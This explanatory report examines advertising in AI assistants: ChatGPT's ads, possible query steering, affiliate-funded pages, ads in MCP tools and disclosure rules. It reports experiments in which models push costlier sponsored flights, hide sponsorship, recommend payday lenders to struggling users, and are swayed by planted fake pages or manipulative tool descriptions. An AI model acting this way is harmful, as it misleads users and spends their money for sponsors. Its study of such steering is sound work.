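OpenAI's income from sources other than ads is probably a better safeguard for now. The company took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, about 20 times its annualized ad revenue in August 2026. Much of its business depends on subscribers and companies that pay for ChatGPT or its models, and a scandal over hidden steering could drive some of them away. If OpenAI comes close to its ad revenue target for 2030, ads will bring in far more than its entire 2025 revenue, and this safeguard will be much weaker.

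### What outside evidence can show

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, uses a large-scale analysis to examine who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Who sees the ads matters for judging whether OpenAI treats its users fairly. But even a complete list of who saw which ad could not show whether the ads change what ChatGPT searches for, because ChatGPT might have run the same searches without them.

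SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, ran 50,000 prompts and found that ChatGPT seldom cited an advertiser in the answer beside that advertiser's ad. If ads could buy mentions in answers, ChatGPT would probably cite advertisers there more often. The result is consistent with answer independence and counts against the idea that OpenAI openly trades citations for ad spending.

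Advertising could still have a weaker effect on which sites ChatGPT cites. In a hypothetical case, buying an ad might raise a shop's citation rate from 1% of relevant answers to 2%. The ad would have doubled the shop's chances of being cited, yet 98% of the answers beside its ads would still leave it out. To detect such an effect, a researcher would need to know how often ChatGPT cited the same shop in response to similar requests when the shop was not advertising.

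Query steering might not raise the overlap at all. If someone asked about a leak and ChatGPT searched for "best washing machines 2026", it would probably cite review sites. The ad below the answer might come from an appliance shop that none of those reviews mentioned. The search would have created a better opportunity for the ad, but the count of shared names would be zero.

A high overlap would be ambiguous too. For someone with a leak, a local repair firm with a good website might be both a useful source and an obvious advertiser. ChatGPT could cite the firm on its merits, and the ad system could separately choose the firm's ad to appear below the answer.

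Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* makes a bolder claim from much weaker evidence. In late January 2026, the agency noticed unusual changes in how ChatGPT treated its clients' brands and traced them back to 1 December. It called the timing a "smoking gun". But the first ads appeared 70 days after the change began, and OpenAI often alters ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to advertising. For example, the jump in single-search answers that came with GPT-6.2 affected paying users, and most paid plans carry no ads. The timing Seer found is as consistent with an ordinary update as with preparation for advertising.

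### How other assistants handle ads

Google mixes ads and AI-written text more closely. When OpenAI announced its plans, Google had already spent months testing ads in AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search service). Digiday reported that Google had also just begun a pilot for retailers who wanted to reach shoppers in AI Mode. Lapis' *What Is LLM Ad Infrastructure?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells advertising software, describes ads inside the lists that AI Mode produces.

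If AI Mode recommends five washing machines and the third is a sponsored listing, someone who misses the label may take it for one of Google's own recommendations. That mistake is less likely in ChatGPT, which places ads below the finished answer. Readers can learn very little about the searches from the layout, though. Google could choose four machines without regard to money and then insert the ad, while another company could steer its queries to favor advertisers and still place every ad at the bottom.

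Google has kept ads out of its Gemini app, which is separate from AI Mode. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the app, according to Fortune, and Lapis still described the app as free of ads in October. Google's statement does not commit it to keeping ads out in the future.

Microsoft shows ads in the consumer version of Copilot. In 2024, it said that each ad would appear below the organic response, with a sentence explaining how it related to the conversation. OpenAI later adopted a similar arrangement. But Microsoft, like Google, could also favor an advertiser in its own search index, and a promise that covered only the query or only the wording of the answer would not prevent that.

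Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that their ads could appear in its shopping assistant, Rufus, and that Rufus might generate accompanying text based on the conversation. Amazon also earns money from sales of unadvertised products. Even without ads, it would therefore still benefit if Rufus recommended buying something on Amazon instead of a free repair, which would earn the company nothing.

Perplexity experimented with sponsored follow-up questions but later withdrew from advertising, so it no longer gains ad revenue when its queries turn towards products.

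Anthropic made the most explicit commitment in February 2026, when it promised to keep Claude free of ads. It said users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers would not influence Claude's responses, and Claude would not include product placements users had not asked for. Like OpenAI's promise, this does not mention search queries specifically, but the omission matters less when there is no ad revenue for a query to increase. The policy could change, though Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

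## What do assistants do when told that an option is sponsored?

OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. It would be much simpler for a company to name its sponsors in the system prompt and let the model decide how much to favor them. Researchers have tested how models respond to such prompts, mostly using invented booking sites and shops. These experiments measure which option a model recommends or buys, not which queries it writes, so they provide only indirect evidence about query steering.

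### A flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. In each trial, a customer needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. One was from an airline that the system prompt named as a sponsor, and it cost $1,200 to $1,500. The other cost $500 to $699.

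One version of the system prompt reads "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines", followed by three names. Wu and colleagues treat this as a suggestion that the model can decline, although it comes close to an order. Two other wordings gave similar results. The researchers picked sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's existing preference for an airline would not distort the averages. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

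Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Both flights were in economy class, so a customer who took the advice would have paid about twice as much for no obvious benefit.

Some customers were well off, such as a neurosurgeon, and others were not, such as a warehouse worker. On average, the models suggested the sponsored flight to the richer customers in 64% of trials and to the poorer ones in 49%. The gap was only 2 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Opus but large for Gemini 3 Pro, though the paper's figures for Gemini are inconsistent. Income may not explain the whole difference, because the richer customers were mostly flying to things like concerts and holidays, while the poorer ones had urgent problems at home or at work.

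Wu and colleagues then told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of suggesting the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars

The log-odds rise as the suggestion becomes more likely. A high β means the model responds to what the ticket would cost this customer, and a high γ means it responds to the website's commission. Most models responded to the customer's cost. They responded less consistently to the commission, though some already favored sponsors so often that they had little room to do it more.

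*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a later reproduction, found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored suggestions by 78 to 80 percentage points. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by 5 points at most, and not always upwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored sponsors because the website asked it to, regardless of how much the website stood to earn, so the revenue r in the u + λr model described earlier would hardly have affected this choice.

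### When the customer has already chosen

In another test, the customer asked to book the cheaper, unsponsored flight by name. Each of the 20 models in the results table still brought up the sponsored flight, which cost twice as much, in at least 31% of trials, whatever the customer's income or the reasoning setting. The table below shows averages for five of the newer models.

| Model | Suggested the sponsored flight when asked for a suggestion | Mentioned it to a customer who had chosen the other flight | Left out prices after mentioning it | Did not disclose the sponsorship after mentioning it |
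|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 71% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 0% | 98% |

The 94% interruption rate in the abstract for GPT-5.1 is the highest of four conditions. The paper's text gives interruption rates of 28% and 50% for Claude 4.5 Opus, well below those in its results table.

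It was mainly older models that hid prices. GPT-3.5, for example, did so in 92% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight. Both older and new models commonly failed to disclose the sponsorship. When Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight, it gave the price but almost never told customers about the sponsorship. It was still the least likely of the five to recommend that flight, and it hardly ever described it more favorably than the one the customer wanted, whereas Grok 4.1 Fast did so more than 90% of the time.

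The disclosure figures are less certain than the others because they depend on how another language model classifies each answer. Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 answers from their own trials. One model flagged undisclosed sponsorship in 5% of the answers, and another flagged it in 33%.

### Are the models just following instructions?

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the flight test only shows models doing what they are told, which is generally good for safety. It adds that the test is not evidence that ChatGPT or any other real assistant steers its users. That is correct, since the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) says that nobody can currently measure whether a particular travel company's assistant favors the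 hotels and airlines that pay the company higher commissions.

But obedience doesn't explain all of the results. In another test by Wu and colleagues, the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. Users asked for help with money problems, such as paying for a younger brother's insulin. The system prompt told each model to promote the sponsors when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of trials, but the nine other models did so in at least 60%. A model that followed the instruction carefully would usually have looked for cheaper help first.

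In Maier and colleagues' version, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned payday lending in all 200 trials, but this count includes answers that warn against such loans. After checking 30 answers, the researchers estimated that this inflated the result by less than 2%, though 30 is too few to rule out a larger error.

The models behaved better when the sponsor's service was merely unnecessary. When asked to solve a math problem while promoting paid study services, every model tried to solve the problem itself. GPT-5.1 never added an advertisement, while Gemini 3 Pro added one to 39% of its answers.

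This kind of promotion can work on people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants choose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers made a random fifth of the books sponsored without telling the participants. People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the assistant tried to persuade them as when the search engine gave those books better placement. The assistants wrote about 67 more words on sponsored books than on the others and attached caveats to the alternatives, but they rarely invented facts.

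The participants may still have liked what they got. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) points out that when the researchers offered people a choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar, those the assistant had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep the book.

### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues reran the flight test on ten open models and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model. They then added one short request to the customer's message.

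| What the customer adds | Sponsored suggestions, ten open models | Sponsored suggestions, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

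The paper's title attributes more to the table than the experiment can support. The request for a table also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule had nearly the same effect without a table, and the experiment didn't test the table alone.

The results suggest that the models followed the website's preference because the customer hadn't stated one. In the original test, the customer needed to reach Mumbai but never mentioned price, so the only stated reason to prefer one flight came from the website. When the customer asked for the cheapest flight, the models nearly always chose it. Telling the model to disregard the sponsors worked almost as well, even though the customer gave no reason to prefer a particular flight. Asking it to act as an independent adviser was less reliable, perhaps because some models treated this as a change of character and kept following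 the website's instructions.

The baseline is less certain than the size of the drop. Three judge models estimated the share of sponsored suggestions in the same answers from the open models at 47%, 65% and 71%. With the table request, all three estimates were below 2%.

GPT-4o suggested the sponsored flight in 26% of trials when the system prompt asked it to favor sponsors but also told it to serve only the customer, and in none when the customer asked for a table. Maier and colleagues note that the customer's short request did more than the website could, but a website that wanted to protect its customers could delete the request to favor sponsors.

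A comparison table also helps only if it contains the right options. In the flight test, the options given to the model already included the cheaper flight. But if someone with a leaking washing machine asks for a table after the assistant has searched only for new machines, the table will compare new machines and omit the door seal, and the user won't learn from it to look for one.

### When the label is on the listing

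A sponsored label can have the opposite effect when the model reads it on a shop's page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had three models each choose one product from a page of eight. The prompt described the model as a personal shopping assistant helping someone find a good product. The researchers assigned labels and positions at random and varied prices and ratings, so they could separate the effect of a label from the quality of the product that carried it.

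For a product with a 10% chance of selection, a "Sponsored" label lowered that chance to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures compare products in the same position, but sellers often buy ads to get a better position. The study's estimates imply that moving such a product from the bottom row to the top, with the label attached, would raise its chance from 10% to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini.

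An "Overall Pick" label, which looks like the shop's own endorsement, raised the same 10% chance to between 20% and 43%. A shop whose labeled ads deter AI shoppers could therefore gain by selling endorsements instead. Qiu and Mei warn that assistants may discount ordinary ad labels and give more weight to signals that seem organic.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found a larger effect when models chose between software tools, one of them described in heavy sales language. Labeling that tool "Sponsored" cut its selection rate by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models and barely changed it in the fifth, DeepSeek-V3. Wang treats this result as exploratory. It covers three product areas where the sales language had been especially effective, so the effect is probably smaller elsewhere.

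*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that work for the user in 1,920 booking scenarios and found that sponsored labels hardly changed how often the agents succeeded. Placement is a separate risk, because an agent that relies on the default order of search results may mistake paid prominence for quality. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a test shop that puts labeled sponsored products near the top of the results and lists the platform's preferred products first by default, though an agent can re-sort or filter the list.

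Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that the models inspected more listings than human shoppers do. A listing's position affected the final choice mainly when the models did little reasoning. An assistant that uses a cheap, fast model for its free users might therefore protect them less from paid placement than it protects its subscribers.

### Who gives the instruction

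The results of the flight test and the mock shop are compatible, because the models learned about the sponsorship in different ways. On the booking site, the business that ran the assistant asked it to favor certain airlines. In the mock shop, the assistant worked for the shopper, and the label was only a fact about a product on someone else's page. Maier and colleagues point out that models give the system prompt a privileged position, which a label on a web page does not have.

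Telling a model about a commercial relationship may affect its choices less than asking it to act on that relationship. In Wang's experiments, a system prompt warned the models that some tools came from commercial partners. The rate at which Claude picked the promoted tool fell by 12 points, while the rates for the other four models hardly changed, with no clear increase in any of them.

In a separate 2026 paper, Wadi and Ma tested the assistant's role more directly. According to Li, they varied whom a shopping agent acted for. Their title states the result: *Whom Do AI Agents Work For? Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders*. This supports the idea that the same model can treat sponsored products differently depending on whom it serves, although the flight and shop tests also differ in prices, number of options and prompts.

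Telling a model to serve the user doesn't always override a company's request to promote sponsors. When Wu and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling the models to act only in the customer's interest, many suggested fewer sponsored flights. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini suggested them more frequently, often in more than 90% of trials. The researchers don't explain why.

### Newer models and earlier steps

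Developers have since replaced the models in the flight test, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but the existing results don't guarantee it. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the larger and more advanced Claude and Gemini models favored sponsors less than their predecessors did, while those in the Grok and open families favored them more. Among the open models that Maier and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-9B (released in February 2026) suggested the sponsored flight in 81% of trials, and Qwen3.6-35B (April 2026) did so in 73%.

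Li's experiment used a more recent model, GPT-6 Sol, and gave it the commercial instruction at an earlier step, when it asked a simulated shopper one question about what mattered to them. A separate recommender then received the products, the question and the answer, and chose a product without being told which one had a sponsor.

One of Li's examples shows how a question can mislead an honest recommender. Headphones A are better on one feature, headphones B are more comfortable, and the two have equal battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the feature where A is better truthfully answers "comfort", because comfort matters a little more to them than battery life. The recommender then picks B, because nobody asked about the feature that would have favored A.

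Li tested two commercial instructions on GPT-6 Sol in 40 cases. The mild instruction said that the platform would benefit from one product but that the model should remain helpful. It changed none of the final choices. The explicit instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's. It raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%, leaving the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. The mild result is encouraging, but it comes from one model in a small artificial shop, and the task was too different from the flight test to show that models have improved.

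A recommender can weigh the evidence fairly and still give bad advice if an earlier step left something out. In Li's test, another model examined 20 of the recommendations that followed the explicit instruction and found all of them consistent with the visible evidence, even though five were clearly poor choices for the shopper. A steered search query could have the same effect as Li's questions, and someone who checked only whether an assistant's answer matched its sources could miss it.

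No published experiment appears to assign sponsors at random and then record the queries an assistant writes. The closest is *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), which counts how often a model's first search mentions a made-up concept from an ad. However, it varies the ad's text instead of telling the model to favor a sponsor.

If a system prompt names a sponsor, that name is in the model's context when it writes search queries as well as when it writes the answer. A model that recommends a sponsored airline might therefore also search for that airline first, and the customer might never see the cheaper flight. Wu and colleagues' test could not detect this because it gave the models both flights at the start.

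## How do affiliate links and paid listings enter what an assistant retrieves?

An assistant can pass on commercial influence even if no one tells it to favor a sponsor, because money may already have shaped the pages and listings it finds. Publishers earn a commission on sales from many "best of" lists, and the operators of some shopping tools earn money from the links their tools return. The assistant's company may earn nothing from either, but the wording of the assistant's queries affects how much of this material it reads.

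### Who earns the commission

An affiliate link contains a code that identifies whoever placed it. When a reader follows the link, the shop records the code and pays a commission, usually on what the reader buys. Suppose the commission is 3%, a washing machine costs $700 and a replacement door seal costs $30. A publisher earns $21 if its list of recommended machines leads someone to buy the washing machine, but only 90 cents if its repair guide leads someone to buy the seal. Publishers therefore have much more reason to write about new machines.

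When an assistant summarizes a publisher's list of recommended products, the publisher earns a commission only if the user opens the page and follows a link, or if the assistant passes the link on. Often the publisher will earn nothing. But its choice of products still affects the answer. If the list leaves out a good product because no shop pays a commission on it, the assistant may leave it out too.

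The operator of a shopping tool can add its affiliate code to the links the tool returns or charge sellers for a place in the results. Users never visit the operator's website and may not realize the assistant used the tool.

The assistant's company can charge merchants a fee when users buy something in the chat. At 4%, a rate OpenAI charged for a while, the $700 machine would bring in $28 and the door seal $1.20. If one in a thousand users with a leak bought the machine this way, the fee would average 2.8 cents per conversation, the same as the extra ad revenue from the buying query in the earlier example. A flat percentage doesn't favor any one seller, but the company earns more when users replace the machine than when they repair it.

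### OpenAI's changing position on purchases

When ChatGPT gained shopping features in spring 2025, OpenAI said it earned no commission on purchases, according to the news site The Keyword. That September it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving the chat. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that merchants would pay "a small fee" on each completed purchase and that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed.

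When several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, so a merchant could improve its position by joining a program that earned OpenAI a fee. The ranking affected which shop made the sale but not which product the user saw. OpenAI said it used this criterion to improve the user's experience, and some shoppers probably did prefer to pay in the chat.

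For merchants on Shopify, a service that runs online stores, the fee on ChatGPT checkout sales was 4% on top of Shopify's own charges, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. The research firm Forrester reports in *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* that OpenAI confirmed the rate to it. Shopify also planned to offer its merchants' products through Google's AI Mode or Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot from 26 January 2026, according to The Keyword.

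OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was directing its business tools toward helping people discover companies and products. People who find a Shopify product in ChatGPT now pay in the merchant's own online store, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*.

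OpenAI's current help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, mentions no fee and states that product results "are not ads". It says ChatGPT ranks merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether they make the product or are its main seller. Another version of the page adds that OpenAI's partnerships do not influence product results. That assurance would be useful because Amazon, which sells many of the products people ask about, announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. It is unclear why the versions differ, and the difference is not evidence that the policy changed.

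According to the help page, ChatGPT also considers what the model generated before looking at any new search results. Brands the model learned about in training could therefore affect the product list as well as the queries.

OpenAI has since returned to payments in another form. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a way for its AI agents to pay on websites with the user's approval. The first users are American subscribers to the Pro plan. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) relays a CNBC report that OpenAI is initially taking no cut of these purchases. Owen's article is also an example of the affiliate business, as it recommends two books about money through Amazon links that contain the site's own code.

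If OpenAI later charged a fee on Wallet purchases, it would have a reason to encourage buying even among users who pay for an ad-free plan.

### Why "best" leads to pages that earn commissions

A query can lead to commercial pages even if nobody has paid for a higher ranking. A search for the best washing machines is a request for a ranked list of products, and such lists are well suited to affiliate links. ChatGPT often adds "best" or "reviews" to its queries, so it will probably find more of these lists than it would by searching for the user's own words.

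The largest study of affiliate pages in search results was done before most assistants searched the web. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues put "best" in front of product categories from two public lists to make 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 unpaid results from three search engines in August 2022, then again about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a service that relays them.

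They counted a page as using affiliate marketing if at least one link matched the patterns of any of nine large affiliate networks, so they will have missed pages that used only smaller networks. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a simple research search engine that matches words in a fixed collection of web pages.

| Pages examined | Share with an affiliate link |
|---|---|
| Google results, through Startpage | 29% |
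| Bing results | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo results | 41% |
| ChatNoir results | 18% |
| English pages in the collection that ChatNoir searches | 2.35% |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging the effect of wording. Affiliate pages were nearly eight times as common in ChatNoir's results as in the collection it searches. Asking for the best product in a category was enough to find them, even on a search engine that marketers had no reason to target. But Bevendorff and colleagues didn't run the same queries without "best", so the product names may account for part of the increase.

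The study's abstract says that most search results use affiliate marketing, which doesn't match these shares. The claim may refer only to pages the researchers classified as reviews, which made up 54% of the Google results and 59% of those from Bing and DuckDuckGo.

Across millions of search results, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average, but the number of links on a page was a poor guide to where that page ranked. Review pages with affiliate links used the most repetitive vocabulary, which the researchers treat as a sign of lower quality. Of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results, they judged only one to be an authentic review site. They classed 14 as magazines or similar publications, 14 as shops, and 11 as spam or sites that mass-produced low-effort reviews.

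These figures are now out of date. Google's ranking updates removed some spam sites during the study, although others came back. On Bing, the 95th percentile for affiliate links per page fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023.

Commissions can also pay for good work. Bevendorff and colleagues cited Wirecutter, a New York Times site that earns affiliate commissions, as an example of an authentic review site. In Rudzki's data, whenever Grok's queries named Wirecutter or Consumer Reports, Grok had added the name itself, as a knowledgeable friend might well do.

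Newer studies count which pages AI search services cite, but none appears to count the affiliate links on them. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) examined 149,912 citations and found that ranked "best" lists made up 35.7% of citations to articles and similar content, or about 21% of all citations. Many of these lists may contain no affiliate links, because three quarters of the citations went to commercial sites owned by companies other than the brand under study, including its competitors. A company that ranks its own product first on its own blog can profit from the resulting sales without earning a commission.

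Exposure to affiliate pages probably varies a lot between assistants. In data from Chen and Koudas, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third-party pages. A provider's site is openly promotional, but a "best of" page can look independent when it isn't.

### Pages written to match an assistant's queries

Sellers have begun writing pages to match the queries that assistants issue, a practice called generative engine optimization. Rudzki suggests that companies present themselves as "best for" a specific need and that car dealers add the details that appear in assistants' queries, such as range and performance. Some of this advice would also help readers, because a dealer's page is more useful when it gives an electric car's range.

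Matching several of an assistant's queries may matter more than ranking first for one. According to Rudzki, the analyst Metehan Yesilyurt found that ChatGPT combines the results of its fan-out queries using reciprocal rank fusion. In the standard version of this method, each page gets

score = 1 ÷ (k + rank for query 1) + 1 ÷ (k + rank for query 2) + …

The constant k is usually 60, and a page scores nothing for a query that doesn't return it. Suppose a repair guide comes first for a query about door seals but does not appear for two queries about buying a machine. It scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A list of the best machines that comes tenth for both buying queries scores 2/70, or about 0.029, and ranks above the guide. If ChatGPT works this way, extra buying queries both add shopping pages and push the repair guide down.

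Pages with affiliate links or paid listings can reach an assistant fairly easily. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that ten AI search platforms repeatedly cited the same websites, many of which let ordinary account holders publish. In controlled experiments, material that the researchers posted on these sites appeared in both the citations and the text of answers. The researchers also bought one commercial visibility service, and the result suggested that a marketing firm could sell this kind of placement as a package. A single purchase can't show how well such services usually work.

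Older search spam had to attract people to read the page. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a real network of pages made for AI search, points out that a page written for an assistant needs no human readers. A company could publish a page that almost nobody visits and still influence what thousands of people hear about its products.

An assistant can retrieve a misleading page without recommending what it promotes. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced some real search results with invented pages promoting a product or service, then checked whether the model recommended it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%.

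Several pages that seemed to come from different sources persuaded the models more than one page did, but repeating the same source made no difference. An assistant searching for products may therefore mistake five similar "best" lists for five independent opinions. Prompting the models to check their sources made this persuasion succeed less often but did not prevent it entirely.

The experiment assumed that the search engine had already returned the invented pages, so it shows how models treat such pages, not how often searches return them. In a separate test with no invented pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents, in 8 of 10 cases. Distrust of unfamiliar products protects users from fake ones but may also hide good new ones.

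With these pages, companies pay writers and marketing firms, and the assistant's maker need not receive anything. The assistant's queries may be entirely honest.

### Ads inside the tools that assistants call

Assistants also search with outside tools, many of them connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. A program called an MCP server describes its tools to the model, which picks one and fills in the input, such as a search phrase. The server returns the results to the model as text. Apps inside ChatGPT use this standard, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026). A search phrase sent to a shopping tool is an issued query, just like one sent to Bing.

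In *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues carried out the first large census of advertising in these tools. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded without requiring a login. They used queries written by a language model to call hundreds of thousands of tools that only look things up. They counted a result as an ad only when there was evidence of a paid relationship, such as a sponsored label or an affiliate code.

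They found evidence of ads on 579 of the open servers (0.57%). The evidence was in the server's description of itself on 495 servers and in the results on 226; 142 servers had both. Ads were even rarer in MCP software that people download and run on their own computers, appearing in 52 of 122,656 packages (0.04%).

The 226 servers returned 5,163 different ads that the researchers could try to trace. Server operators had placed 54.4% of them, ad networks and other outside sources had placed 4%, and the source of the remaining 41.7% was unknown. Operators therefore placed about 93% of the ads with a known source, though this may be too high because operators' ads are the easiest to trace. Most were affiliate links.

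An affiliate link added by an operator may do the user no harm. If a tool picks the best washing machine and then adds the link, the user gets the same recommendation and the operator gets a commission. It becomes a problem if the operator leaves out machines that earn no commission or moves them down the list. The census can't rule this out, because it records what each tool returned, not what it would have returned without the commission.

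The assistant often can't tell which results earn money. Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, 30% named the advertiser, and 28.7% stated the commercial relationship. In 64.9% of cases the link hid its destination, most often by passing through an address on the operator's own server. EasyList, the best-known list that web browsers use to block ads, recognized only 4.5% of the links. Even when a tool labels an ad, the model may drop the label from its answer.

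### Adding "buy" changes the ads

Pouryousef and colleagues also tested whether a query's wording affects which ads come back. They gave 137 tools two topics each, with each topic sent once by itself and once as "buy [topic] online". They repeated all four queries in five rounds, 15 minutes apart, to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs.

To compare two sets of ads, they used Jaccard similarity:

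J = number of ads in both sets ÷ number of different ads in the two sets combined

The similarity score, J, is 1 when two sets of ads are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Repeating a query gave an average J of 0.928, so the ads hardly changed by chance. Adding purchase intent lowered J by 0.382, to about 0.55. Two lists of ten ads would have about that score if they shared seven ads. Changing the topic altogether lowered J by 0.416, only slightly more than adding purchase intent did.

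The tools differed widely, which these averages don't show. In the full experiment, which included another 34 tools, changing the topic had no effect on the ads in 45% of them and replaced nearly all the ads in 29%.

The researchers gave those 34 tools a different second wording, "how does [topic] work", which lowered the similarity by 0.510, at least as much as adding "buy" did in the other tools. This shows that the ads change with the wording, but not that purchase words have a special effect. The researchers also didn't measure what each ad paid. Someone who wants to buy a washing machine should get different results from someone who wants to know how one works, so some of the change probably reflects good search.

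The wording of a query can still affect how much the operator earns. Suppose a shopping tool earns the same 3% commission as the publisher above. A sale earns the operator 90 cents if the assistant searches the tool for "washing machine door seal" and $21 if it searches for "buy washing machine online". The operator would earn more from the second query even if it led to a sale only one-twentieth as often.

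The operator writes the tool's description and the names of the input fields, which the model reads before writing the query. It could name the search field "product to buy" or instruct the model to include a budget. An assistant trying to help with a leak might then fill in "washing machine". If this happened regularly, it would amount to steering queries to earn commissions, and the assistant's company might neither profit from it nor know about it.

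Nobody has reported a tool with ads that uses its description to shape an assistant's queries, but Pouryousef and colleagues cite research in which manipulative words in tool names and descriptions made agents choose one server over another. They suggest testing whether tools with ads request more information from assistants than similar tools without ads. Comparing the queries that assistants write for the two kinds of tool would show whether the descriptions also change the queries' wording.

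### Which source matters more today?

Someone who asks an assistant what to buy is currently much more likely to get advice drawn from affiliate-funded pages than from ads in a tool. However, the figures for the two aren't directly comparable, because the 0.57% for ads covers MCP servers of every kind, including many unrelated to shopping, while the 29% to 42% for affiliate content covers pages that search engines returned for product reviews. The share of shopping tools with ads could be far higher than 0.57%.

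A count of servers also doesn't measure how much people use them. One popular shopping tool could handle more requests than thousands of obscure servers. The census couldn't cover 159,724 servers that require a login, and it recorded only the ads that its own queries brought up.

Advertising in tools could grow quickly, because the businesses that would supply it already exist. Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 ad networks that target AI agents and chat apps. Of these, 107 place ads only in the apps, but 27 run their own MCP servers and 39 offer software that developers can add to agents or tools. So far, only ten of the open servers mention any of these networks in their descriptions.

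## What must be disclosed, and do the rules reach hidden queries?

Advertising disclosure rules mostly concern things people can see, such as ads, rankings and recommendations. A query issued by an assistant is none of these, and no American, EU or British rule appears to require the assistant's maker to show users what the assistant searched for. But general bans on misleading consumers could cover a steered query, especially if the company has promised that ads do not influence the assistant's answers.

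Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to repair a leaking washing machine. The company that runs the assistant has trained it to change "repair" to "buy" in its search queries, because conversations about buying earn more from ads. The assistant reads pages about new machines and summarizes them accurately. No seller paid to appear in the answer, and the only ad, for an appliance shop, is clearly labeled and appears below the answer. Nobody has caught a company doing this, but the case is a useful test of whether the law would require the company to disclose the change.

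### American rules on labels and paid rankings

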